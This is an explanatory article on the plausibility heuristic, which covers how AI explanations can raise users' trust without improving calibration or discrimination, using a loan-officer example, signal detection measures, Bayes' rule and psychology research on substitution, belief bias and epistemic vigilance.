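# The plausibility heuristic: why explanations can raise trust without improving calibration

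## What is the plausibility heuristic?

The plausibility heuristic is a mental shortcut for judging advice that comes with reasons. When people cannot easily check the advice, they accept it if the reasons fit what they already believe. Most of the relevant experiments concern advice from AI systems, but people can use the same shortcut to judge advice from other people, such as a doctor.

A loan officer at a bank uses an AI system that rates an applicant as high risk and lists three reasons: eight months in the current job, debts that take up half the applicant's income, and two missed payments last year. The officer has seen similar applicants default, so the reasons make sense to her and she accepts the rating. She has not looked up how often such applicants default in the bank's records or checked whether the rating depended on those three facts. Those checks would have taken an afternoon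 and perhaps required data she does not have, while she could see within seconds that the reasons made sense.

The officer may well have been right to accept the rating, because its agreement with her experience is some evidence that it is correct. But a wrong rating can come with equally sensible reasons. A trainee surgeon with a new job, large student debts and two payments that failed when she changed banks would get the same list of reasons, and she might be a very safe borrower. If the reasons for wrong ratings sound about as good as the reasons for right ones, they raise the officer's trust in both.

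### The terms

An explanation consists of the reasons a person or system gives to support advice, whether or not those reasons describe how the advice came about. The officer's three reasons could come from a feature-based explanation, which shows how much each input (income, debt, time in the job) contributed to an AI system's prediction. SHAP and LIME are the common methods for computing such explanations. A large language model (LLM), an AI system that generates text, would write her a paragraph of reasons instead.

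Her mental model is her set of beliefs about what causes or predicts default. Plausibility is how well an explanation fits the mental model of the person judging it, so the same three reasons may be plausible to her and implausible to a colleague who regularly lends to young doctors. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023), a critique of how researchers evaluate explainable AI (XAI), also treats plausibility as a comparison with what people already know. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) instead defines it as how convincing an explanation is to humans. Explanations that meet one definition usually meet the other, but a long, confident paragraph may convince someone who has no beliefs about the subject for it to fit.

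Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the process that produced the advice. Suppose the system marked the applicant down mainly for her postcode, and a separate program wrote the three reasons afterwards. The officer's explanation is then plausible but unfaithful, and she cannot tell. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who understood the system well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

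Faithful explanations would not necessarily solve the problem, as a thought experiment from Jacovi and Goldberg suggests. In it, a system highlights the parts of a text that supposedly drove its answer. When the answer is right, it highlights random meaningful words; when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. The highlighting has nothing to do with how the system reached its answer, but users would still do better with it, because the explanations look silly exactly when the answer is wrong. Conversely, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on LLM explanations, points out that an LLM can give a wrong answer along with a faithful account of the reasoning that led to it.

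A mental model or an AI system is valid if the relationships it relies on hold in the world, and an explanation is valid if its reasons are true and support the advice. Suppose that a short time in the job does not predict default among trainee surgeons, but both the officer and the AI system treat it as a warning sign. The explanation can then be fully faithful and plausible while giving her a bad reason. The match will also feel to her like a second opinion, even though she and the system are making the same mistake.

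Trust is a person's belief that the advice or its source is right, and researchers usually measure it by asking people for ratings. Reliance is acting on the advice, which they measure by watching what people do. In their influential review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See similarly treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. They note that an operator may trust an automated system but not use it because there is no time to engage it. The loan officer could do the opposite and follow a rating she doubts because forty files are waiting. If the rating is wrong, following it is overreliance, whether or not she trusted it.

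### A hundred cases

Suppose a user works through 100 yes-or-no cases with an AI system that gets 80 of them right. When the user rejects the system's answer, they give the opposite one, so rejecting a wrong answer makes the final answer correct. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the pattern that worries researchers.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 70 | 76 |
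| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 8 | 14 |
| All answers accepted | 78 | 90 |
| Final answers correct | 82 | 82 |

Without explanations, the user gets 82 cases right by accepting 70 right answers and rejecting 12 wrong ones. With explanations, the user still gets 82 right, but by accepting 76 right answers and rejecting 6 wrong ones. Someone who tracked only acceptance would conclude that explanations made people much more willing to use the system, while someone who tracked only accuracy would see no effect. Both would miss that the user now catches only 6 of the system's 20 errors, down from 12. If a missed error costs the bank more than a needless objection does, the explanations have done harm.

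Explanations made the user worse at discrimination, which means being more confident in, or more ready to accept, right advice than wrong advice. Without explanations, the user accepted 87.5% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, a gap of 47.5 percentage points. With explanations, the user accepted 95% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, a gap of 25 points.

Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics for tasks in which people must pick out a signal from noise, offers a better measure than the raw gap. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people checking AI output. Let H be the share of wrong answers that the user rejects and F the share of right answers that she rejects by mistake. Then

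d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and zero means none. In the example d′ falls from about 1.40 to about 1.12.

The same theory separates discrimination from leniency, which is how readily a person accepts answers of any kind. Leniency is not always bad. When an AI system is right four times out of five, a suspicious user gains by objecting less. If the explanations had only made the user more lenient and left d′ at 1.40, she would have accepted about 12 wrong answers along with the 76 right ones, and her final score would have risen to 84. In the table she accepts 14 wrong answers, and the two extra errors cancel the gain.

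*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) reports a contrasting case, in which people's discrimination improved. In the study, 200 people judged whether an AI system's answers were right, using only the confidence score it displayed. They saw no explanations, but learned after each of 50 trials whether they had judged correctly. Where the scores were a fair guide, the share of right answers that participants called correct rose from 72% to 90%, and the share of wrong answers they called correct fell from 48% to 18%. The system was right exactly half the time, so overall acceptance fell from 60% to 54%, while the accuracy of their judgements rose from 62% to 86%.

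### Calibration is a different thing

Calibration is agreement between how confident a person is and how often they, or the source they are judging, are right. In *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, Steyvers and Peters (2025) give the standard example of someone who reports 75% confidence across many answers and is well calibrated if 75% of them are correct. In *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024) apply the idea to machines, where trust is calibrated when a worker's belief in a system's trustworthiness matches how trustworthy it actually is.

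A person can have calibration without discrimination. Someone who knows that the AI system is right 80% of the time, and so puts 80% confidence in every answer, is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which answers are wrong. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, imagine the opposite case, a quiz-taker who gives 90% confidence to each of her correct answers and 80% to each of her errors, but gets only 60% of the questions right. She is badly overconfident, yet her ratings perfectly separate her right answers from her wrong ones.

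*CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for studying trust in AI systems, measures the trust a person places in a system minus an estimate of how much trust it deserves. A large positive gap is over-trust, and a large negative one is under-trust. We can use this gap to see how a general rise in trust affects two users of the system that is right 80% of the time. Suppose that explanations add 8 points to each user's confidence in every answer.

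The first user is wary. She averages 70% confidence in right answers and 50% in wrong ones, or 66% overall, which is 14 points too low. The rise brings her to 74%, only 6 points too low, so her average calibration improves. The second user is credulous. He averages 90% and 70%, or 86% overall. The same rise takes him from 6 points too high to 14, so his average calibration gets worse.

Neither user has become any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Each is still 20 points more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, and still ranks the answers in the same order from most to least doubtful. For people who began by trusting too little, a blanket rise in trust does improve average calibration, so the complaint that explanations raise trust "without improving calibration" is too broad. But the rise doesn't help them identify which answers to reject, which is usually why they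 wanted an explanation.

Calibration and discrimination have to be measured separately. For calibration, researchers often use expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. For discrimination, they often use the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

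*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) used both measures. Participants read an LLM's answer to a question with its explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. In one experiment the researchers varied the length of the explanations. Longer ones made people more confident but didn't reliably change discrimination, which stayed near chance. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 when the LLM gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". This is good evidence that trust can rise without discrimination improving, but weaker evidence for the plausibility heuristic. On the multiple-choice questions most participants lacked specialist knowledge, so they had little of a mental model for an explanation to fit, and may have trusted the longer explanations simply for their length.

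Many studies cannot show the separation. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) observes that much of the research still measures trust with one overall self-report, which gives a level of trust but nothing to compare it with. Behavioural measures can be just as uninformative. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers have used the number of times people follow an AI system's predictions as a sign of both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance. In the hundred cases, that number rose from 78 to 90, but the increase alone does not show whether trust became better calibrated.

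### Where the name comes from

"Plausibility heuristic" is a rare term, not a standard one in psychology or AI research. Harsha Sammangi and Poloju Pravalika use a version of it in a 2026 study of managers who made pricing, lending or inventory decisions with AI assistance. Alongside an experiment on how explanations affected those decisions, they analysed 40 interviews with participants and identified six mechanisms. They call one of these "plausibility heuristic substitution", in which people rely on the surface coherence of an explanation instead of checking independently. Interviews can reasonably suggest such a mechanism but are poor proof of it, since people are often wrong about why they accepted something.

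Other researchers have named types of explanation rather than the heuristic itself. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, call explanations with high plausibility and low faithfulness "bogus explanations". *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* uses "misleading explanations" only for plausible reasons given for wrong decisions. The terms overlap but differ, because a bogus explanation can accompany a correct answer.

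The underlying ideas are older. The word "substitution" recalls Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick's 2002 hypothesis that people facing a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing the switch. According to Klein et al. (2023), the organisational theorist Karl Weick held that plausibility, more than accuracy, drives how people make sense of events. In *The Knowledge-Fitting Theory of Plausibility*, Connell and Keane (2003) proposed that people judge a scenario's plausibility by how well it fits what they know. They also complained that cognitive scientists had long neglected plausibility as a subject in its own right. In *A Model of Plausibility*, Connell and Keane (2006) still found researchers using it as a measure in experiments on other topics and seldom asking how people judge it.

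## How do people judge whether an explanation is plausible?

The loan officer accepted the high-risk rating within seconds, but psychologists would divide her judgment into four steps. First, she wanted to know whether the rating was right but instead asked herself whether the reasons for it made sense. Second, she compared those reasons with her mental model of who defaults. Third, the match made her feel that she understood the rating. Fourth, that feeling led her to stop looking for mistakes. Researchers have mostly studied these steps separately and without AI systems, using descriptions of imaginary students, sentences about broken cups and logic puzzles about cigarettes.

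### Answering an easier question

Kahneman and Frederick call the first step attribute substitution. In his 2002 Nobel lecture, Kahneman explains that a person who has to assess one property of something (the target attribute) may instead assess a related property that comes to mind more readily (the heuristic attribute). For example, someone who wants to estimate how many long-distance relationships end within a year may actually report how easily examples of quick break-ups come to mind, even though they understand the question.

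For the officer, the target attribute is the chance that the rating is right, and the heuristic attribute is how well the reasons fit what she knows. Kahneman expects people to substitute the heuristic attribute for the target attribute when the two are related and the heuristic attribute is far easier to assess. Both are true here.

Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested the idea with a sketch of an invented graduate student, Tom W., who was orderly, wrote dully and liked corny puns. They wrote the sketch to resemble students in small fields more than those in large ones. One group of participants ranked nine fields by how closely Tom W. resembled a typical student in each, and another estimated how many students each field had. A third group, all psychology graduate students, ranked the fields by how likely Tom W. was to be studying them. The researchers told them that the sketch came from personality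 tests of doubtful value, taken when Tom W. was in high school.

With such poor evidence, the third group should have relied mainly on the sizes of the fields. Resemblance was negatively correlated with size (−0.65), so the likelihood rankings should have tended to be the reverse of the resemblance rankings. Instead the two matched almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97. These are correlations between group averages, so they don't show that every participant judged likelihood by resemblance, but such a close match is hard to explain otherwise.

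A second test shows why adding detail to an explanation can mislead. Participants read about Linda, a philosophy graduate with a strong interest in social justice, and 89% of those who ranked statements by probability put "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". The longer statement can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But it does fit Linda's description better, and 85% of a separate group ranked it higher for resemblance. Similarly, each reason added to an explanation is one more claim that could be false, but if it fits what the reader knows, it may make the explanation seem more convincing.

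Kahneman does not think there is a fixed list of heuristic attributes. In one study he describes, students reported how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had been on in the past month. The answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but the correlation was 0.66 when the dating question came first. If students can judge their happiness by their dating lives, people could judge whether advice is correct by how plausible its explanation is. This flexibility is also a weakness, because it makes new substitutions easy to propose. The Tom W. design would properly test this one. One group would rate how well each explanation fits what they know, another would rate how likely each piece of advice is to be right, and the researchers would choose cases in which the best-fitting explanations accompany the worst advice.

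Some of these results may instead reflect how participants interpreted the question. When people estimated the chance that a basketball team would win, their answers correlated at 0.99 with other ratings of the teams' relative strength, and Kahneman grants that they may reasonably have thought the question was about strength. Similarly, a participant asked how much she trusts a piece of advice may assume that the researcher wants her opinion of the reasons. If so, her rating measures plausibility directly and no substitution has taken place.

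### Comparing the reasons with a mental model

Connell and Keane propose that people judge plausibility in two stages. In the comprehension stage, people form a picture of what they have read and use their knowledge to connect its parts. In the assessment stage, they judge how well that picture fits what they know. It fits well if many separate pieces of knowledge support the connections (corroboration). It fits less well if the connections are long and convoluted (complexity) or require things that nobody has mentioned (conjecture).

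Connell and Keane wrote a computer program, the Plausibility Analysis Model (PAM), that carries out both stages on pairs of short sentences. It searches a store of everyday facts for ways to connect the second sentence to the first. It then calculates a rating from 0 to 10 using three numbers: how many connections there are, how many conditions each requires on average, and how many don't depend on an unmentioned object or event. Four connections with three conditions each give a rating of 7.1, and three such connections give 6.5. If one of those three depends on something unmentioned, the rating drops to 6.1. The table shows the results for one set of sentence pairs that all begin with a waitress dropping a cup.

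| What happened next | Connections found | PAM's rating | People's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cup smashed | 11 | 8.7 | 9.8 |
| The cup was delicate | 1 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| The cup glistened | 2 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| The cup floated | 0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

Across 60 sentence pairs, PAM's ratings correlated with people's at 0.776, accounting for about 60% of the variation in people's ratings. Connell and Keane did not adjust the store of facts to improve the match. People gave the highest ratings when the first event could have caused the second. These pairs averaged 7.8, compared with 2.0 for unrelated pairs.

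The loan officer could easily connect missed payments to default, because the applicant might be short of money, badly organised or unwilling to pay. Suppose instead that the AI system had found, correctly, that people who apply after midnight default more often. The officer would have to invent a story about insomnia or desperation to make sense of this, so a valid reason would seem implausible to her. She also can't tell how often any of these stories happens from how many she can think of. She might easily think of three ways that a short time in a job could lead to default, even if only 2% of applicants who are new to their jobs default.

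A feature-based explanation lists what counted towards a prediction but leaves the reader to work out why those things should matter. That may make it more persuasive than it should be. In two experiments, Connell (2004, *Making the Implausible Plausible*) found that people rated a normally implausible scenario as more plausible when the task encouraged them to connect its events. An officer who supplies the missing causes herself may likewise find an explanation more plausible.

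Word choice seems to matter less. In an earlier study, Connell and Keane (2004) described the same events in different words, varying how closely the words were associated in ordinary text, and found no reliable effect on plausibility. *The plausibility transition model for sensemaking*, by Klein, Jalaeian and colleagues, cites this study as evidence that closely associated words make an explanation more plausible, but Connell and Keane concluded that they do not.

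Klein and colleagues' own theory deals with longer explanations, such as the account of an accident. In their view, people build a story that leads from a starting state to the outcome, and judge each transition by imagining it. If the causes they know of would produce the next state, the transition seems plausible. If not, they feel a strain, which they try to relieve by looking for more information, doubting facts that don't fit, or making assumptions. When the strain becomes too great, they give up the story and look for another.

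Unlike Connell and Keane's theory, this one bases plausibility judgements on effort rather than the number of connections. Klein and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The captain considered two stories, that the approaching aircraft was an airliner and that it was a military plane preparing to attack. Some facts fitted neither story. According to Klein and colleagues, the captain rejected the airliner story because the facts that didn't fit it took more effort to explain away.

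Another case from Klein and colleagues shows how a usually reliable mental model can make a wrong explanation seem plausible. When Air France flight 447 crashed in 2009, they argue, the junior pilot believed that the aircraft's computers would prevent a stall. This was true as long as the sensors worked, but ice had blocked them. The pilot kept climbing. The stall warning then went silent because the plane was flying too slowly for it to operate, and they suppose that the pilot took the silence as good news. They acknowledge that others blame the pilot's training.

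These cases illustrate the theory better than they test it. Klein and colleagues derived it from 23 cases, chosen partly for their rich detail. Klein was the only reviewer, and he examined the cases by imagining himself in the place of the people involved. Reconstructing a captain's reasoning from reports in this way also involves building a plausible story.

### A formula for reading an AI system's explanation

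Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, turned the comparison into a formula and tested it on an AI system that labels photographs. Their explanations were saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the system's label. They propose that people begin by expecting the system to give the label they would give themselves. People then compare the system's map with the map they would have drawn to justify each possible label, and shift towards the label whose map matches better. In symbols,

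P(c | e, x) ∝ P(c | x) · p(e | c, x)

where

- x is the image, c is a possible label and e is the saliency map
- P(c | x) is the person's belief, before seeing the map, that the system chose label c
- p(e | c, x) is how likely the person would be to offer that map as an explanation for label c
- P(c | e, x) is the person's belief, after seeing the map, that the system chose label c
- the sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results for all the labels still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

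Yang and colleagues calculate the middle term from the similarity s between the system's map and the map that people draw for label c, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means a perfect match:

p(e | c, x) = λ · exp[−λ(1 − s)]

λ sets how quickly a mismatch counts against a label. The exponential shape comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard's law of generalisation, under which people extend what they know about one thing to another less as the two become less alike.

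The calculation can be illustrated with an image that the system had labelled a quill, though participants who saw no explanation mostly expected it to say toaster. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a person starts with a belief of 0.70 in "toaster" and 0.30 in "quill". The system's map has a similarity of 0.3 to the map the person would draw for a toaster and 0.8 to the one for a quill, and λ is 4. The term for the map is then 4 × exp(−2.8), or about 0.24, for "toaster" and 4 × exp(−0.8), or about 1.80, for "quill". Multiplying by the starting beliefs gives about 0.17 and 0.54. Scaled to add up to 1, these become 0.24 and 0.76, so the person now expects "quill".

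Only the difference between the two similarities matters. If both had been 0.8, the map would have matched both labels well, but the person's belief would not have changed. This judgement is more careful than the loan officer's because it compares the explanation with both possible answers. She asked only whether the reasons fitted a high-risk rating, not whether they would have fitted a low-risk one almost as well. The experiment showed both labels on the screen, which may have encouraged participants to compare them, whereas advice usually comes with a single answer.

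In the experiment, 41 people predicted the system's labels for 89 images without explanations, and 46 did so with saliency maps. Other participants marked the regions they thought important for each label, and the researchers averaged these drawings to get the human maps. People without explanations expected the system to be correct in 73% of their predictions, although it had mislabelled 59 of the 89 images. This supports the idea that people start by assuming that the system will label images as they would.

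The saliency maps helped people notice when the system got an image wrong. On those images, the share of people's predictions that were correct rose from 33% to 47%. On images the system got right, the share fell from 86% to 83%, presumably because the system sometimes reached the right label using odd regions of the image. The map made people's predictions worse for 33 of the 89 images.

The formula's predictions had a rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) of 0.86 with people's answers, image by image. Part of this agreement comes from the starting beliefs, which the researchers took from participants who saw no explanations. Yang and colleagues had not planned this correlation in advance, but they had planned two tests that give better evidence for the comparison. The full formula predicted answers to images left out of the fitting more accurately than the starting beliefs did alone. It also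 did better than a version that compared the maps pixel by pixel, which is a less natural method.

This result does not directly test the plausibility heuristic, for two reasons. First, the researchers averaged drawings made by other people, so they did not measure each participant's own mental model. Second, participants predicted what the system had said, not whether it was right. A person can infer from a strange map that the system probably said "quill" and still be certain that the picture shows a toaster.

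### How a good fit ends the search

Nguyen (2021), in *The Seductions of Clarity*, argues that people stop checking an explanation once they feel they understand it, because they treat that feeling as a sign that they have thought enough. Practical questions always have more evidence to look at, and attention is limited, so people need a low-effort way to decide when to move on. They keep inquiring until the matter feels clear. This feeling has to be separable from real understanding, because making sure that they had really understood would take the exhaustive inquiry they are trying to avoid.

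Nguyen describes the feeling as a small epiphany when scattered information falls into place, followed by a sense of facility, when explanations come easily and you could pass them on to someone else. The loan officer gets both from her three reasons. They let her recognize a familiar type of borrower in a thick file, and she could now defend the rating to her manager. She would feel the same if one of the reasons were false and she stopped investigating before she found out.

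Klein and colleagues draw a similar stopping rule from their accident reports. People can always ask another question about why something happened, so they stop deepening a story when it seems plausible enough. On both accounts, stopping is generally sensible, but a story can seem plausible enough before people notice the error in it.

There is little direct evidence that people stop checking an explanation once it feels clear. Nguyen cites findings that people more readily believe familiar ideas and statements in legible type, but these concern what people believe rather than when they stop checking. Nguyen mainly argues that the hypothesis would explain many things, including the appeal of conspiracy theories and official rankings, but acknowledges that this only makes it plausible. To test it, researchers would have to vary how clear an explanation feels and measure how long people keep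 checking.

### Belief bias

The closest older evidence comes from research on belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) gave students short arguments, told them to treat the information given as true, and asked whether the conclusion necessarily followed from it.

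Suppose that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. These premises imply that some cigarettes are not addictive, which few people believe. Nearly everyone believes that some addictive things are not cigarettes, but the premises don't imply this, because both could be true if the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes.

The table shows how often students accepted each kind of argument. The three experiments had 24, 64 and 32 participants.

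| Argument | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 8% | 13% | 6% |

Across three experiments, students accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones by 38, 49 and 47 percentage points when the conclusion was unbelievable, but by 0, 20 and 24 points when it was believable. In the first experiment, therefore, students accepted arguments with believable conclusions equally often whether or not they were valid.

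Some of the difference might be due to leniency. Students accepted almost every argument with a believable conclusion, so their acceptance rates for valid and invalid arguments couldn't differ much. The measure d′ is meant to show how well people tell valid arguments from invalid ones, regardless of how lenient they are. In the third experiment, it was still about 0.9 for believable conclusions and 1.6 for unbelievable ones. But d′ assumes that people's impressions of valid and invalid arguments are equally spread out. If they aren't, leniency can lower d′ even when people discriminate just as well.

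The usual explanation for the pattern is selective scrutiny, in which people look at the conclusion first and examine the logic only if they find the conclusion hard to believe. The students' accounts of their reasoning give this some support. In the second experiment, 48 students explained their answers or thought aloud. Given a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion, 29 accepted it, and 24 of these mentioned both premises. Only one of the 19 who rejected it mentioned both. The students may have made some of these remarks to justify answers they had already chosen. In a later study, *Belief Bias, Logical Reasoning and Presentation Order on the Syllogistic Evaluation Task*, belief had the most influence on students who began with the conclusion, and those who began with the premises reasoned better.

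In *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, Newstead, Pollard and colleagues compared selective scrutiny with a rival explanation, that people misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily. An invalid conclusion may still be compatible with the premises, so students unsure whether to accept it might judge it by whether they believed it. Evans and colleagues had tried to rule out this confusion in their third experiment by telling students twice to say yes if and only if the conclusion followed. Students still accepted 67% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, about the same as in the second experiment.

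Selective scrutiny can't fully explain these judgments either. If people stopped checking whenever a conclusion was believable, students would have accepted valid and invalid arguments for believable conclusions equally often, but they did so only in the first experiment. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* infers from how long people inspect each part of an argument that they often notice a conflict between belief and logic and then work to resolve it. People probably check less, but don't always stop checking, when a conclusion fits what they believe.

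Belief bias also differs from the plausibility heuristic in that the students were reacting to the conclusion, whereas the loan officer was reacting to the reasons. An officer who had already decided that the applicant was a bad risk might accept almost any reasons for a high-risk rating, including ones she would find weak in another file.

### Explaining something makes it seem likelier

People who keep thinking may still not do so impartially. Derek Koehler's 1991 review *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* covers experiments in which people became more confident that something was true after explaining why it might be or imagining that it was. In one well-known example, Lee Ross and colleagues had people read a patient's case history and explain an event from the patient's later life, such as a suicide or a run for political office. Even after learning that the event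 was hypothetical, the participants rated it as more likely than did people who had not explained it.

Koehler argues that people have to assume temporarily that a hypothesis is true in order to explain it. That assumption shapes how they interpret the evidence and what further evidence they look for, and some of its influence remains when they judge how likely the hypothesis is. For example, a loan officer who asks why an applicant might default will notice the missed payments and overlook six years of rent paid on time.

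The participants in these experiments mostly wrote their own explanations, while people who receive advice read someone else's. Reading an explanation may have a weaker effect than writing one, because it takes less effort and leaves more room for doubt. But readers who have to supply the causes behind a list of factors do some of the explaining themselves.

### Checking against beliefs as a defence

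Comparing an explanation with prior beliefs can lead to error, but Dan Sperber and colleagues, in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), treat it as a normal defence against being misled. People get much of their knowledge from others, who may be mistaken or dishonest, so communication would not be worth the risk if listeners believed everything they heard. Listeners protect themselves by judging the source's competence and honesty, and by checking the content against what they already believe. The second check takes little extra effort, because understanding a message already brings the relevant beliefs to mind.

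A listener doesn't always reject a claim that conflicts with her beliefs. If she has little confidence in the source, she can dismiss the claim. If she trusts the source and holds the conflicting belief only weakly, she can change her mind. If she is confident in both, she has to examine each more closely. Reasons are useful here because a speaker she doesn't fully trust can use them to show her that the claim follows from things she already accepts.

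Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, develops the argument in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He thinks that people are much less gullible than psychologists often suppose, and that plausibility checking tends to make them too stubborn. If people relied on it alone, they would reject many true but surprising claims that good arguments can persuade them to accept. On this view, a loan officer who accepted any reasons the AI system gave would be worse off than one who checked those reasons against her experience.

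Some of the experiments support the defence. Yang and colleagues' participants got better at spotting the AI system's errors because its maps looked wrong to them, and Evans and colleagues' students rejected about nine in ten invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. However, the same students accepted most of the invalid arguments whose conclusions they believed. Checking against prior beliefs catches only the errors that clash with them, so its value depends on how often wrong advice comes with reasons that sound wrong.

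People might use plausibility only as a filter, so that implausible explanations lower their trust in the advice and plausible ones leave it unchanged. Or they might take a plausible explanation as evidence that the advice is right, and trust it more than they would have with no explanation. An experiment that compares only plausible with implausible explanations would find the same difference in trust either way. To tell which is happening, researchers need a third group that receives the advice alone.

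## When is a plausible explanation likely to be valid?

Saying that plausibility and validity coincide only when the model is valid is ambiguous, because "the model" could mean either the loan officer's mental model of who defaults or the AI system that rates her applicants, and one can be valid when the other is not. The AI system affects which reasons the officer sees, and her mental model determines which of those reasons seem plausible to her.

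### Four combinations

The table gives two examples of the case in which both are invalid and one of every other combination. In these examples, missed payments predict default, a missing phone number predicts nothing, and trainee surgeons usually repay their loans no matter how new they are to the job.

| Officer's mental model | AI system | Rating and reason | Plausible to her? | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
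| Valid | Valid | High risk, because the applicant missed two payments | Yes | Yes |
| Valid | Invalid | Low risk, because the form has no phone number | No | No |
| Invalid | Valid | Low risk, because the applicant is a trainee surgeon | No | Yes |
| Invalid | Invalid, same error | High risk, because a trainee surgeon has been in the job for only eight months | Yes | No |
| Invalid | Invalid, different error | Low risk, because the form has no phone number | No | No |

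The system might have learned its rule about phone numbers from a year when staff at a branch in a wealthy suburb left the phone number box blank. If the explanation cited that rule, an officer with a valid mental model would find it absurd and rightly ignore the rating. So plausibility can be a good guide even when the AI system is invalid, as long as the explanation is faithful. An unfaithful explanation might have mentioned the applicant's steady income instead, and the officer would have noticed nothing odd.

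A valid AI system is not enough either. An officer who thinks that everyone new to a job is a bad risk will find a trainee surgeon's low risk rating implausible, and the bank will lose a good customer. The simple answer is therefore closer to the truth if "the model" means the officer's mental model.

A field experiment suggests that such conflicts affect decisions. Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024), in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, gave counsellors at a public employment service an AI system that predicted which jobseekers were at risk of long-term unemployment. Some counsellors also saw SHAP explanations. Their decisions were worse when the explanation conflicted with their beliefs about a feature it displayed. Wan and colleagues argue that an explanation can draw attention to the conflicting feature and away from other relevant ones, so a counsellor could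 be right about that feature and still decide badly.

When both are invalid, the result depends on whether they make the same mistake. Suppose the officer believes that people who leave out their phone number are hiding from creditors, while the system treats the blank box as a good sign. She rejects the system's bad reason, but her own belief is no better. If she and the system share the mistake about trainee surgeons, nothing alerts her to it. In *Behavioral Decision Theory*, a review of research on judgement and choice, Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) made a similar point about comparing people's judgements with mathematical models of a task. They wrote that even when the two agree, both may misrepresent the world in similar ways, so researchers should compare each with the world before comparing the two.

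People and AI systems are likely to share errors if they learned from the same material. For example, if a bank's loan officers tended to reject applicants who were new to their jobs, a system trained on the officers' past decisions would probably do the same. Its explanations would then seem sensible to the officers partly because it had copied their habit.

### How much a plausible explanation should change a person's mind

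Real mental models are only partly valid. The officer is right about missed payments but wrong about trainee surgeons, and she has to judge each rating without knowing which kind of case it is. She needs to know how often right ratings come with plausible explanations and how often wrong ones do.

Suppose the AI system is right 70% of the time, and gives plausible explanations for 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. In 100 cases, the numbers would be as follows.

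| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible explanation | 63 | 9 | 87.5% |
| Implausible explanation | 7 | 21 | 25% |

A plausible explanation should therefore raise her belief in an answer from 70% to 87.5%, and an implausible one should lower it to 25%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

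P(right | plausible) = P(plausible | right) × P(right) / [P(plausible | right) × P(right) + P(plausible | wrong) × P(wrong)]

= (0.9 × 0.7) / (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.875

The rule is easier to read in terms of odds. Before she sees the explanation, the odds that the answer is right are 7 to 3. A plausible explanation multiplies them by

P(plausible | right) / P(plausible | wrong) = 0.9 / 0.3 = 3

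which makes them 7 to 1. This number is the likelihood ratio, and it gives the condition exactly. A plausible explanation is evidence for the advice only if the ratio is above 1, meaning that right advice comes with plausible explanations more often than wrong advice does. The share of right answers with plausible explanations cannot settle the matter alone, even if it is 90%.

Now suppose that plausible explanations accompany 90% of wrong answers too. The likelihood ratio is 1, and the table changes.

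| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible explanation | 63 | 27 | 70% |
| Implausible explanation | 7 | 3 | 70% |

The officer should now be 70% confident whether or not the explanation is plausible. If she still assumes the rates in the first table, she will be 87.5% confident when the explanation is plausible, which is 17.5 percentage points too high, and her confidence will be 45 points too low in the ten cases where it is implausible. If she takes the opposite answer in those ten, she corrects three errors and introduces seven, so 66 of her final answers are right, compared with 70 if she had accepted every answer. Under the rates in the first table, the same policy would have given her 84 right answers.

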